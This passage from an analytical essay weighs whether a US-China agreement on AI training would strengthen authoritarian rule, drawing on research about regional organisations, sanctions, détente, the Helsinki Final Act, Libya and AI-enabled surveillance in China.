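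Armed rescue is the rarest kind of help and has the most visible effect. Days after the Gulf monarchies promised Bahrain money, Saudi-led troops entered the country under the Gulf Cooperation Council's flag, and Bahrain's democracy score fell markedly afterwards. The Soviet Union used the Warsaw Pact as cover for the interventions it led in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Moscow made the decisions, but the Polish and East German leaders wanted a tough response in 1968 because they feared that Czechoslovakia's reforms would spread. The monarchs at Troppau had the same fear about the revolution in Naples in 1820. But rulers can't rely on rescue. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation has never sent troops to save a member's government, even though protesters have overthrown several in Kyrgyzstan.

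### Whether the help keeps rulers in power

The political scientist Maria Debre calls such organisations dictators' clubs. She argues in her book *How Regional Organizations Sustain Authoritarian Rule* that they also shield members from the effects of sanctions. She had earlier tested the general claim on 120 countries under authoritarian rule and 70 regional organisations between 1946 and 2010. The book's larger dataset covers 72 organisations and 119 regimes up to 2020, according to a CIA review (2025).

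For each country and year in the earlier test, Debre identified the most authoritarian organisation the country belonged to and averaged the democracy scores of the other members. Countries whose fellow members were highly authoritarian (one standard deviation above the mean) could expect about 70 years of authoritarian rule before becoming democracies, compared with about 40 years for countries whose fellow members were much less authoritarian (one standard deviation below).

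Membership gave no such protection against coups and other changes from one authoritarian regime to another. The Southern African Development Community stood by Zimbabwe's Robert Mugabe when he faced defeat in the 2008 election, but did nothing when his own party and army removed him in 2017. Debre suggests that rulers help one another against threats that might spread to their own countries, as popular uprisings often do but palace coups seldom do. Neither the wealth of an organisation's members nor the presence of a dominant regional power made a clear difference, so political backing may matter more than money.

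Cottiero and Haggard looked for smaller changes in 103 countries between 1951 and 2010. They averaged the democracy scores of a country's fellow members across all its regional organisations, then tracked the country's own score on a scale from 0 to 10. When fellow members were one standard deviation (1.87 points) more authoritarian, the country's score was lower by 0.07 points after one year, 0.18 after three and 0.31 after five.

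Even the five-year effect is modest. Boix's estimate of how income affects democracy suggests that a rise of roughly 15% in income per head would eventually cancel it out, although the two studies measure democracy differently. The effect also disappeared when Cottiero and Haggard gave richer fellow members more weight. They think this is because so much wealth belongs to democracies.

Cottiero and Haggard also found that countries sharing more organisations with Russia tended to be less democratic five years later, while those sharing more with China tended to be more democratic. They included these figures only as controls, and many organisations contain both Russia and China, so the results don't show that China spreads democracy. They still matter for an agreement with China, because they count against the idea that any formal tie to Beijing strengthens dictatorship.

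The most serious problem is that secure or determined rulers may choose to join such organisations. A king who intends to crush all opposition might join the Gulf Cooperation Council and also jail his critics. The council would then appear to cause repression that would have happened anyway. To address this, Cottiero and Haggard compare each country with itself over time. They also estimate how likely each country is to join authoritarian organisations and control for that likelihood, but this correction is only as good as the estimate, and no dataset records how determined a ruler is. Debre controls for economic growth, natural resources and the type of regime, none of which measures determination.

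It is also hard to separate the effect of regional organisations from that of geography, because their members are mostly neighbours. Gleditsch and Ward, in *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization*, point out that democracies and transitions to democracy cluster geographically. A dictatorship surrounded by other dictatorships might last because its people see no successful revolt nearby, whatever its organisations do. When Debre accounted for the share of autocracies in each region, her result held but was slightly weaker statistically.

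Authoritarian organisations probably prolong authoritarian rule, since the statistics are consistent with well-documented cases such as Bahrain. But the figure of 30 extra years probably overstates the effect of membership itself, because it may also include the effects of determined rulers and authoritarian neighbours.

### Organisations that support democracy

Earlier research found the opposite effect. In *Democracy from the Outside-In*, Pevehouse (2002) reported that membership of regional organisations was correlated with transitions to democracy between 1950 and 1992. In a later book, Pevehouse attributed this partly to regional organisations' influence on business leaders and the armed forces, which can bring down a new democracy if it threatens their interests. A regional organisation can reassure these groups or increase the penalties for a coup. In 1996, for example, Paraguay's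 partners in the trade bloc Mercosur backed the elected president when the army's commander tried to force him out.

Poast and Urpelainen (2015), in *How International Organizations Support Democratization*, found a more limited benefit. They followed 79 countries from 1965 to 2001 and recorded 34 returns to authoritarian rule. Some young democracies survive because almost everyone has accepted elections, while others have just been lucky so far. This difference can't be observed directly, so they used a statistical model to estimate the probability that each democracy was secure. Joining more international organisations made democracies more likely to become secure, especially after military rule, but did not help those that were still fragile survive. They explain that most organisations can train officials and share expertise but have no troops to stop a coup.

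Their evidence does little to show whether it matters that fellow members are democracies, because they counted every organisation a country joined after democratising. Democracies also choose what they join, as dictators do. Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse (2013) report in *Human Rights Institutions, Sovereignty Costs and Democratization* that new democracies tend to enter the more demanding human rights institutions. The leaders of these democracies can use the obligations to lock in liberal policies. Anna Meyerrose's *Eroding Democracy from the Outside In* even links delegating policy to international organisations with democratic backsliding.

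Research on dictators' clubs is compatible with research on democratic organisations. In both cases, organisations seem to help member governments pursue domestic aims they already share, and it's hard to tell how much would have happened without the organisations. The United States and China would not share such an aim if they signed a treaty.

### What carries over to an agreement on AI

Debre, Cottiero and Haggard left out narrow technical bodies such as the Union of Banana Exporting Countries, because they expected support for rulers to come from organisations that deal with politics or security. A treaty on AI training doesn't fit either group, because its purpose is narrow but concerns national security.

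Applied to such a treaty anyway, the statistics predict that China would become slightly more democratic. Suppose China belongs to four organisations whose other members average 3 out of 10 for democracy, and the United States scores 8. A treaty between the two countries would raise the average for China's fellow members to 4. By Cottiero and Haggard's estimate, China's own score should then be about 0.16 points higher after five years. There is no good reason to expect a cap on training to have that effect, but the estimate is no reason to expect it to make China less democratic either.

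The motive for helping would also be weaker, because the United States doesn't fear that a revolution in China would spread to America. But it might still want a partner that can carry out an agreement. George H. W. Bush signed the nuclear arms treaty START in Moscow on 31 July 1991. The next day, in Kyiv, he warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism", partly because he feared what would follow if the Soviet Union broke up. Ukrainians still voted for independence four months later, and in 1992 Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over the Soviet Union's obligations under the treaty. A president who feared that unrest would leave nobody in charge of China's data centres might give Chinese protesters a similar warning, which might also have little effect.

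Recognition is the kind of help, among the five, that would carry over most easily to an AI agreement. When Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed their first nuclear arms agreements in 1972, they also signed a statement of principles that promised relations based on sovereignty, equality and non-interference. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 repeated the promise but added commitments on human rights. A summit on AI would give Xi Jinping a similar success to display at home, even if the treaty dealt only with chips.

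Enforcing an AI treaty could help authoritarian governments pursue opponents abroad. If the treaty made unauthorised training a crime, governments would need to exchange names and evidence, and might agree to extradite suspects. China could then accuse an exiled engineer of planning a forbidden training run. This accusation would be harder to make convincingly than one of separatism, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and leaves physical evidence. The risk of abuse would be greater if the treaty also covered vague offences, as Russia wanted the UN Cybercrime Convention to do.

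Money and technology would matter little in a simple cap on AI training, but a great deal in a joint project or in MacAskill's proposed deal, which would give China a share of the wealth from superintelligence. Election monitoring has no counterpart in an AI treaty.

A treaty that begins with two parties may later admit others, such as Russia or Gulf monarchies that are building large data centres. Cottiero, Hafner-Burton and colleagues (2024), in *Illiberal Regimes and International Organizations*, argue that the influence of illiberal governments depends on who belongs to an organisation and how it makes decisions. If most parties were authoritarian and a majority could change the rules, they might use the treaty's inspectors against their critics. An authoritarian majority could form even if no new party joined. Debre and Sommerer, in *The Third Wave of Autocratization and International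 Organization Membership*, describe a return of autocratic clubs in Southeast Asia and Southern Africa as existing members have become less democratic.

An ordinary treaty on AI would not oblige anyone to send troops to protect a government, but an AGI-enforced treaty could protect one without troops. If the treaty guaranteed sovereignty broadly enough to cover uprisings, the AI systems policing each country would have to protect the government from the population. Their designers would have built them so that they could not change sides, unlike Austria, which turned against Russia six years after a Russian army had rescued it.

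## What outside pressure has achieved and what trading it away cost

An agreement can help a ruler without giving him money or troops, if democracies drop their sanctions and criticism in return for his signature. How much his people lose depends on how much that pressure was achieving.

### Whether sanctions make countries more democratic

The best-known statistical study, Peksen and Drury's *Coercive or corrosive* (2010), used data on many countries from 1972 to 2000 and found that sanctions reduced political freedom, both immediately and over a longer period. According to Rodríguez's summary of the study in *Sanctions and Imports of Essential Goods* (2022), the average democracy score from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' freedom, fell by 7% in the year after sanctions began, and by 16% if the sanctions were extensive. Peksen and Drury's explanation is that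 sanctions increase discontent, which rulers then suppress.

But not all sanctions are meant to promote democracy; some are meant to stop a nuclear programme, for example. Wahman and von Soest (2015), in *Are democratic sanctions really counterproductive?*, therefore sorted sanctions against authoritarian states from 1990 to 2010 by their stated goal. Sanctions in general did not raise the level of democracy. Those explicitly intended to promote democracy were associated with higher levels of democracy and a greater chance that the leader or the regime would fall.

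*The Underestimated Effect of Democratic Sanctions* (2014), by the same two researchers, describes some of the cases. When Guatemala's president dissolved parliament in 1993, the United States and its allies imposed sanctions, the army removed him, and an interim president took over. Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, agreed to hold elections after the United States withheld aid and blocked loans in 1992, but he continued to dominate the country until 2000. Sanctions on Zimbabwe and Belarus achieved nothing comparable.

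A newer study finds the opposite for the same kind of sanctions. *Re-examining the effects of Western sanctions on democracy and human rights* covers 1990 to 2021 and compares countries in 60 cases where sanctions were imposed with countries that were not under sanctions that year. It gives most weight to comparison countries with similar records of coups, disputed elections, protests and civil conflict, and similar votes at the United Nations. On V-Dem's scale of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, sanctions lowered a country's score by about 0.06 in the year they began, 0.08 the next year and 0.07 the year after. Uzbekistan and Vietnam were about 0.06 apart in 2022.

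In the same study, sanctions imposed for other reasons, such as drug trafficking, had no strong effect on democracy, so economic damage alone seems unlikely to explain the harm. Rulers may react more harshly when they are pressed to hold free elections, because they could lose office. The shift after about 2005 from broad embargoes to sanctions on particular officials and industries did not help, and the harm may have grown.

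Neither result is secure, because governments usually impose such sanctions after a coup or a stolen election, which lowers a country's score anyway. The newer study's correction for this is imperfect, because coups are so rare that good comparisons are scarce, and the sanctioned countries still had slightly more of these events. Some of the measured harm may therefore come from the coups. The earlier study could make sanctions look better than they are, because it included only countries that were already undemocratic when sanctions began, and many military rulers hold some kind of election within a few years whether or not anyone punishes them. The newer study has the better design, so the evidence leans towards harm in the short run. It follows countries for only three years, so it provides little evidence about longer periods.

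The effect of sanctions also depends on the type of government. In *International Sanctions and Constitutional Compliance* (2026), Gutmann, Langer and Neuenkirch examined whether governments in 182 countries obeyed their own constitutions between 1962 and 2022. Democracies obeyed their constitutions more when under sanctions, while autocracies obeyed theirs less. A democratic leader has to worry about angry voters, while an autocrat may be able to direct public anger at foreign countries. In *Sanctions can be counter-productive in instigating democratic reform in authoritarian regimes*, Grauvogel and von Soest (2015) found that sanctions strengthen a regime that succeeds in using them to justify its rule. Farzanegan and Gutmann (2025) cite research in which comprehensive sanctions increased support for Iran's government.

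Money for a country's own activists may make sanctions work better. In *Amplifying and nullifying the impact of democratic sanctions*, Pospieszna and Weber found that sanctions generally had a positive effect on democracy between 1989 and 2015. Aid that went through independent groups strengthened this effect, while aid that went through the target government weakened it.

China is unlike most of the countries in these studies. In *Are all dictators equal?*, von Soest and Wahman found that some of the world's most repressive regimes had never faced sanctions, and that Western governments chose weak targets that seemed likely to give in. If sanctions achieve so little even against these targets, they would probably achieve less against China, which can retaliate by withholding goods that Western factories need.

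### Sakharov's warning

The Soviet Union was a strong target too, and in the 1970s the West had to decide what to ask of it in exchange for better relations. The physicist Andrei Sakharov had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb before he became the country's most prominent dissident. In August 1973 a deputy chief prosecutor warned him that his meetings with foreigners could help their intelligence services. Sakharov responded by inviting some 30 Western correspondents to his apartment on 21 August, as he recalled in *Sakharov: Years In Exile*.

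Sakharov said that détente, the relaxation of tension between the superpowers, would be dangerous if the Soviet Union dictated its terms and did not become more democratic. A Chronicle of Current Events' *About Sakharov, Dec ’73 (30.11)* (2016), a translation from the dissidents' underground bulletin, gives part of his reasoning. Western trade would free the country from economic problems it could not solve alone, so it could concentrate on becoming stronger. The West would then face a more powerful state that Soviet citizens still could not restrain. In a passage that the Sakharov Center quotes, he called this "capitulating to the growing power of the USSR".

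Sakharov wanted détente and had argued since 1968 that it and democratisation would support each other. The New York Review of Books argued at the time that he had never imagined a limited détente that would become an obstacle to democratisation. There was some evidence in 1973 that détente was becoming one. The New Republic's *Detente and Dissent* reported that the Kremlin was cracking down to show its people that friendlier relations abroad did not mean more freedom at home. Two dissidents, Pyotr Yakir and Viktor Krasin, confessed in a closed court and had to repeat their confessions to the press.

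Soviet newspapers also attacked Sakharov. The US National Academy of Sciences warned its Soviet counterpart that harassing or detaining him would damage scientific cooperation, and the ten-day campaign against him then stopped abruptly, according to Time. The American scientists could make this threat only because détente had created exchanges that Soviet scientists did not want to lose. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ended détente, the authorities banished Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky without a trial. By then the West had suspended much of what it could have threatened to withdraw.

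The Sakharov Center judges that Sakharov's alarm about détente proved unfounded, as did some of his hopes. The Soviet Union indeed did not use détente to defeat the West. But Western governments and legislators attached conditions to it, so the outcome does not show that unconditional détente would have been harmless.

### The Jackson-Vanik amendment

The most famous condition concerned the right to emigrate. In August 1972 the Soviet Union introduced a tax on educated emigrants that could amount to several years' salary and fell mainly on Jews hoping to move to Israel. Senator Henry Jackson and Congressman Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to a trade bill. The amendment denied normal tariffs and government-backed credit to communist countries that restricted emigration, although the president could grant a waiver. Sakharov publicly urged Congress to pass it. President Gerald Ford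 signed it into law in January 1975, and Moscow rejected the trade agreement within days.

| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union (approximate) | Relations with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 | Arms talks have begun |
| 1973 | 35,000 | Congress is debating the amendment |
| 1975 | 13,000 | The amendment is law |
| 1979 | 51,000 | A new arms treaty, and hopes of a waiver |
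| 1986 | 900 | Several years of hostility |
| 1989 | 71,000 | Gorbachev's reforms |

Threatening to withhold trade benefits seems to have worked better than withholding them. Moscow stopped collecting the tax in the spring of 1973, while Congress was still debating the amendment, and emigration fell once the Soviet Union had lost the benefits. But most of the rise in emigration came too early for the amendment to have caused it, since about 32,000 Jews left in 1972. Henry Kissinger, who ran American foreign policy under Nixon and Ford, maintained that quiet diplomacy had produced the rise and that the public demand undid it. His critics could answer that quiet diplomacy works better when Congress is threatening harsher measures.

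Emigration was highest when the Soviet government hoped for something from Washington, and it almost stopped when relations broke down. In this case pressure depended on cooperation. Pressure also won only concessions that the Soviet leaders could safely make. Letting 51,000 people leave in one year mattered enormously to those people, but it did not weaken the party's hold on power, and it rid the party of some of its critics.

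### Suri and the fear of unrest

The historian Jeremi Suri makes a harsher case against détente in *Power and Protest* (2003). In the late 1960s, students and workers protested in Paris, Berlin, Prague and many American cities, while the Cultural Revolution threw China into chaos. He argues that leaders on both sides of the Cold War felt threatened by their own citizens and turned to one another for stability. Summits made leaders look indispensable and moved important decisions into secret talks between a few men, whom protesters could not reach. In his view, détente was a conservative policy that preserved the existing order within states as well as between them.

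If Suri is right, détente was meant partly to give both democratic leaders and dictators the relief from pressure that critics of cooperation fear. His account fits Mao Zedong and Richard Nixon fairly well. Mao had used the army to end the disorder he had started, and Nixon faced huge demonstrations against the Vietnam War. Their 1972 meeting in Beijing raised both men's prestige at home, and Nixon asked for no political reform in return.

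Other motives can explain most of the same decisions. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly as many long-range nuclear missiles as the United States, so both had a reason to limit them. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, which gave Mao a strategic reason to approach Washington. The superpowers had set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, five years before the worst of the unrest. Suri's evidence that leaders welcomed détente's effect at home is stronger than the evidence that they would have stayed apart without that effect.

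The domestic benefit was also unreliable. Nixon resigned in 1974, two years after his triumphs in Beijing and Moscow. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev stayed in power until he died in 1982, but the agreement he considered one of his greatest successes gave his critics something to use against him.

### The bargain at Helsinki

That agreement was the Helsinki Final Act, which the leaders of the United States, Canada and 33 European states signed on 1 August 1975. The Soviet Union had wanted such a conference for two decades, mainly to make the West accept the borders that the Red Army had drawn in 1945. The Final Act declared Europe's frontiers inviolable, though states could change them peacefully and by agreement. The signatories also promised not to intervene in one another's internal affairs.

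In exchange, Western European diplomats insisted on commitments to human rights and easier contact across borders. The seventh of the document's ten principles is respect for human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion. A further chapter, the "third basket", promised easier family visits, marriages across borders and access to foreign newspapers. The signatories said that all ten principles applied equally, so a government could not cite non-intervention to override human rights.

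The Final Act was not a treaty, and no court could enforce it. But the signatories had promised to publish the text at home, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full. The signatories also agreed to meet again in Belgrade in 1977 to review their compliance. Many emigrants from Eastern Europe thought Ford had betrayed their countries by signing, because Moscow seemed to have received recognition in exchange for promises it would ignore.

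In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov announced in Sakharov's apartment that volunteers would monitor whether the Soviet Union kept its promises. The Moscow Helsinki Group collected complaints from prisoners, religious believers and people who could not emigrate. It sent reports to journalists and the governments that had signed, and foreign radio stations broadcast the contents into the Soviet Union. Similar groups appeared in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. The United States Congress created a commission to monitor the same promises.

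About 240 people signed Charter 77 in Prague in January 1977. The Czechoslovak government had just published two United Nations human rights covenants among the country's laws, and had confirmed at Helsinki that it would respect them. Charter 77 compared these texts with what officials did, noting, for example, that people lost their jobs for their opinions and that children could not attend university because of their parents' views. The signatories denied being an opposition party and asked only that the state obey its own law. This made it awkward for the government to call them foreign agents, although it did so anyway.

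Both governments retaliated. A Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile, and by September 1982 so few members of the Moscow group were still free that it disbanded. The Czechoslovak police interrogated the philosopher Jan Patočka for hours shortly before he died in March 1977, and Václav Havel, a playwright and spokesman for the Charter, spent almost four years in prison from 1979.

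### Whether Helsinki helped to end communist rule

The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the human rights provisions contributed significantly to the end of communist rule. Dissidents could demand that their rulers keep the promises they had signed. Western governments that would have preferred to drop the subject had to raise it at every review meeting. When Mikhail Gorbachev wanted normal relations with the West, he found that better treatment of dissidents had become one of the conditions. He allowed Sakharov to return to Moscow in December 1986, during a review meeting in Vienna.

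Economic decline and Gorbachev's choices are the main rival explanations. The Soviet economy was stagnating, oil prices collapsed in 1986, and Gorbachev decided not to use troops to save the governments of Eastern Europe. The order in which the communist regimes fell does not fit Thomas's account well. Romania had signed the Final Act but had hardly any organised dissidents, and its regime fell within weeks of Czechoslovakia's. The Soviet Union, where the monitoring began, lasted two years longer. The loss of Soviet protection explains the timing in Czechoslovakia, but not in Romania, which had long kept its distance from Moscow. Romanians had endured years of severe shortages and had just seen the neighbouring regimes collapse.

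Thomas's account better fits what came next. In November 1989 Czechoslovakia's rulers needed someone to negotiate with, and the Charter's signatories were ready. Havel became president on 29 December. Romania had no comparable group, and former communists took over after a bloody week. Helsinki probably did little to bring the regimes down, but it sustained a small group of people who could replace them, and it may have made Gorbachev's decision to tolerate critics easier.

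The Final Act also shows that a promise of non-intervention doesn't have to end deliberate pressure. When Soviet diplomats complained of interference at the Belgrade meeting, Western diplomats could point to the human rights principle in the same document. If the Final Act had contained only the clauses on borders and non-intervention, Orlov would have had no human rights commitments to monitor.

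### China after 2001

The United States later gave up a form of pressure on China in the hope that trade would do more. Under the Jackson-Vanik amendment, China needed a new presidential waiver every year to keep US tariffs on its goods low. After the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the annual decision became a debate about human rights. China sometimes made a gesture beforehand. In May 1990, a few weeks before the decision was due, it released 211 people detained after the protests.

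But Washington never carried out the threat. Bill Clinton tied the low tariffs to progress on human rights in 1993, then dropped the condition a year later even though China had met little of it. In 2000 Congress agreed to make the low tariffs permanent once China joined the World Trade Organization, which it did in December 2001. Clinton joked that controlling the internet would be like nailing jelly to a wall, and argued that economic freedom would lead Chinese people to demand more political freedom.

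The democracy indices do not bear him out:

- V-Dem's electoral democracy score for China was roughly 0.1 out of 1 in 2001 and about 0.07 in the early 2020s.
- Freedom House gave China its lowest mark for political rights in 2001 and has done so ever since. Its overall score out of 100 fell from 15 in the 2017 edition to 9 in the 2021 edition.
- The Political Terror Scale, which grades political imprisonment, torture and killing by the state from 1 (least) to 5, has given China a 4 in most years both before and after 2001.

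China's real income per head, meanwhile, grew about fivefold between 2001 and 2023. Boix estimates that a 10% rise in income eventually adds about 0.02 to a country's democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, which implies a gain of about 0.34 for China. He used a different index, and the full effect may take longer than two decades, but so far China's score has fallen.

The indices don't show what China would be like if it had stayed outside. Lawyers, journalists and bloggers gained some freedom during the 2000s, and Xi Jinping may have tightened control because he saw where that could lead. The party also had more money for police and surveillance, partly because of exports. Trade has therefore failed to bring democracy, at least so far. But the pressure that Washington gave up had freed prisoners without changing the system, and it was weakening because Beijing had learned that the president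 would always sign the waiver.

### Libya

A deal can relieve pressure on a ruler for a few years and still fail to save him. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its chemical weapons and its nuclear programme, which had centrifuge parts but no bomb. He had been seeking better relations for years, and the United States had invaded Iraq that March with the stated aim of removing such weapons. Washington lifted most of its sanctions on Libya in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Oil companies and European prime ministers returned.

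Western intelligence services also helped Gaddafi against his opponents. In March 2004, British intelligence gave information that helped the CIA seize the exile Abdel Hakim Belhaj and his pregnant wife in Asia and deliver them to Tripoli, where the regime imprisoned him for six years. The British government apologised in 2018. During this period, cooperation did relieve pressure on the regime, because disarmament brought Gaddafi money, respectability and the capture of his enemies.

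None of this protected Gaddafi when Libyans rebelled in February 2011. A month later the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and NATO aircraft bombed his army until the rebels won. The rebels killed him in October. The governments that made the 2003 deal with him had never formally promised to defend his rule, and they gave priority to the people he was threatening to massacre.

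Other rulers took Libya as a warning against disarming. North Korea's foreign ministry said in March 2011 that Libya's disarmament had been "an invasion tactic to disarm the country". Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader at the time, mocked Gaddafi for handing over his equipment in exchange for promises. When an American official suggested in 2018 that North Korea should follow the Libyan model, its diplomats reacted furiously. Rulers act on the lesson they believe, even though it is uncertain whether Libya could ever have built a bomb or whether a bomb would have stopped the rebels.

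Libya shows that a bargain with an authoritarian government can end once the other side is no longer willing to keep it, which is reassuring for anyone who worries about entrenchment. But in negotiations over an AI agreement, a ruler who remembers Gaddafi has one more reason to keep the dangerous technology, or to insist on a guarantee that nobody can withdraw.

### How much pressure is left to give up

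Democracies still impose many sanctions. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) reports a steep rise in the number of programmes in force, from about 200 a decade earlier. But many of these are unrelated to elections, and the United States has cut much of its other work to support democracy.

Before 2025 Congress set aside nearly $3 billion a year for democracy programmes abroad. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the cancellation of 83% of the programmes run by USAID, the main American aid agency, which had managed much of this money. The agency stopped operating independently in July. The administration also withheld money from the National Endowment for Democracy, which funds activists and independent media, and proposed to end its annual grant of $315 million. Courts and Congress resisted some of these cuts. Radio Free Asia, which had reported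 on Xinjiang and Tibet in local languages, suspended its news operations at the end of October 2025. If Pospieszna and Weber are right, cutting support for independent groups also makes the remaining sanctions less effective.

American diplomats also criticise less now. In July 2025 Rubio told embassies not to comment on whether foreign elections were fair unless the United States had a clear interest in doing so. European governments have not filled the gap, and Britain is cutting its own aid budget to 0.3% of national income by 2027.

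The pressure that remains can still win concessions. In December 2025 Belarus freed 123 prisoners, including the Nobel laureate Ales Bialiatski, and the United States lifted sanctions on Belarusian potash, a fertiliser ingredient. Alexander Lukashenko stayed in power and could still arrest other people. As with the emigrants of the 1970s, the pressure had not changed the government, but Washington's offer to lift it helped particular people.

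Other governments put only modest deliberate pressure on China to reform. A US law in force since June 2022 bars imports from Xinjiang unless the importer can show they were made without forced labour, and several Western governments have sanctions on a few Chinese officials. The much larger restrictions on advanced chips are meant to limit China's military and technological power, and Washington has not offered to lift them if China holds elections. Lifting the chip restrictions in exchange for an AI agreement would strengthen China's government but would not remove a demand for reform.

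An American negotiator in late 2026 would therefore have little US support for Chinese democracy left to trade away. The greater loss could come later if the United States signed a permanent promise to stay out of China's internal affairs, because a new president and Congress could then no longer restore the broadcasts and grants.

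## How AI changes the pressure on rulers from within

Most dictators have more to fear from people at home than from foreign governments. Sanctions and foreign broadcasts are intermittent, but a ruler always needs taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials. AI could do much of what these people do. Whether that makes cooperation with dictators more harmful depends on how foreign pressure works once the population has lost its leverage.

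### What rulers need people for

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and had even more informers. On 9 October that year, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi knew a lot about the opposition, but the regime could no longer count on anyone to shoot. Local party officials and police commanders decided not to use force, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

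Rulers also need money and skilled work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites the historian Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them for taxes, labour and military service. Kulveit and colleagues think this reliance helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after about two generations, because their authoritarian governments had to invest in education and the rule of law.

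A government needs its citizens less when it has another source of income. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from something like oil. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on how AI could change rulers' incentives, compares two of them, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income slightly above $8,000 a head, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman reduced child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money.

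The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom the essays quote, attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan took power during a rebellion and won people over with public services. So even a ruler who doesn't need taxes may look after people who could overthrow him. AI could remove both the need to tax people and the threat of revolt.

### How AI could remove each need

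About 60% of US national income goes to workers. If AI did most of the work, that money would go to the owners of AI systems and chips, and governments would tax a few large companies instead of millions of workers. Corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. A government that relied on them would get no financial return from schools. *The Intelligence Curse* adds that AI, unlike oil, doesn't run out, so such a government would also lack the reason oil states have to train people for other industries.

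AI weakens one of the better hopes for cooperation, that it will make countries richer and therefore more democratic. Boix found that growth made countries more democratic, but his data end in 2000, and all the growth they cover depended on human workers. A country that gets rich on AI may develop more like Equatorial Guinea, which grew rich on oil and stayed authoritarian, than like South Korea, which became a democracy as it industrialized.

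AI could also replace the people who enforce a ruler's orders. Surveillance systems can find the organisers of a protest before it starts, and autonomous weapons won't refuse to fire. AI officials, if the ruler can control them, won't take bribes, build their own power bases or object on moral grounds. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt such systems without any plan to oppress anyone, because the systems are cheaper and because a state that keeps relying on people may fall behind its rivals. Rivalry between states would then help remove the pressure on rulers from within, which is a problem for anyone who wants to preserve rivalry to keep dictators under pressure.

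This may happen slowly or not at all. The resource curse is disputed. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) compared countries with their own past over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people gradually lose influence, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a chip shortage or an agreement to restrain AI could interrupt that progress.

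A ruler who automates his army no longer needs a million willing soldiers, but he does need the engineers who maintain the systems, and perhaps a foreign supplier of chips. This gives the engineers leverage over him, though they might use it to demand money and privileges instead of elections.

### Facial recognition in China

The best evidence that AI already helps an authoritarian government resist pressure from its population comes from China. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected news reports of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. They also searched about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between police or other security agencies and makers of facial recognition AI.

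Security agencies bought facial recognition AI in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit below the province, rose by one standard deviation, its agencies bought 0.2 standard deviations more of this AI in the next quarter, as well as more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers and more of the recruits worked at desks, so AI was already replacing some of the people who patrol the streets.

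It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the places with the most unrest bought the most AI. The researchers therefore used differences in weather, since a thunderstorm can stop a local crowd from gathering when people are protesting elsewhere in China. Weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect in prefectures where security agencies had already bought one standard deviation more AI. Where they had also bought cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no such difference, nor did AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies.

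This is good evidence, but it has limits. Prefectures chose how much AI to buy, and those that bought more may also have controlled people better in other ways. The result held when Beraja and colleagues accounted for police hiring, and past unrest did not explain it. But their basic estimate of the reduction is only weakly statistically significant, and the protest count depends on news from a country that censors its news.

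Repression also helped the companies. After its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 49%. Many of these were for ordinary commercial customers, probably because the firm had learned from government data such as street video. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. An authoritarian government's spending on control can therefore strengthen its AI industry, which then gives the government better tools.

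Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against covid lockdowns despite the surveillance cameras. The government lifted most restrictions within weeks, partly because of the protests and partly because it could no longer contain the outbreak and the economy was weak. The police later used phone data and cameras to track down some of the protesters, so surveillance still made protesting more dangerous.

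### Who buys surveillance AI abroad

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), a second study by the same economists, found 1,636 export deals between 2008 and 2021, including 250 by Chinese companies and 215 by American ones. American companies sold mostly to mature democracies, while Chinese companies' deals were split almost evenly between mature democracies and all other countries. China's other advanced exports, such as robots, did not similarly favor authoritarian customers.

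Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. They also bought more Chinese weapons in those years, but they did not import more American surveillance AI. Mature democracies showed no such pattern.

Election quality later declined in countries that bought more Chinese AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues don't conclude that the AI caused this, since a government determined to keep power might both buy it and rig elections. Only one of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 light importers. If those six countries had been distributed at random among the 44, at most one would have been a heavy importer about 11% of the time, so the gap could easily be luck.

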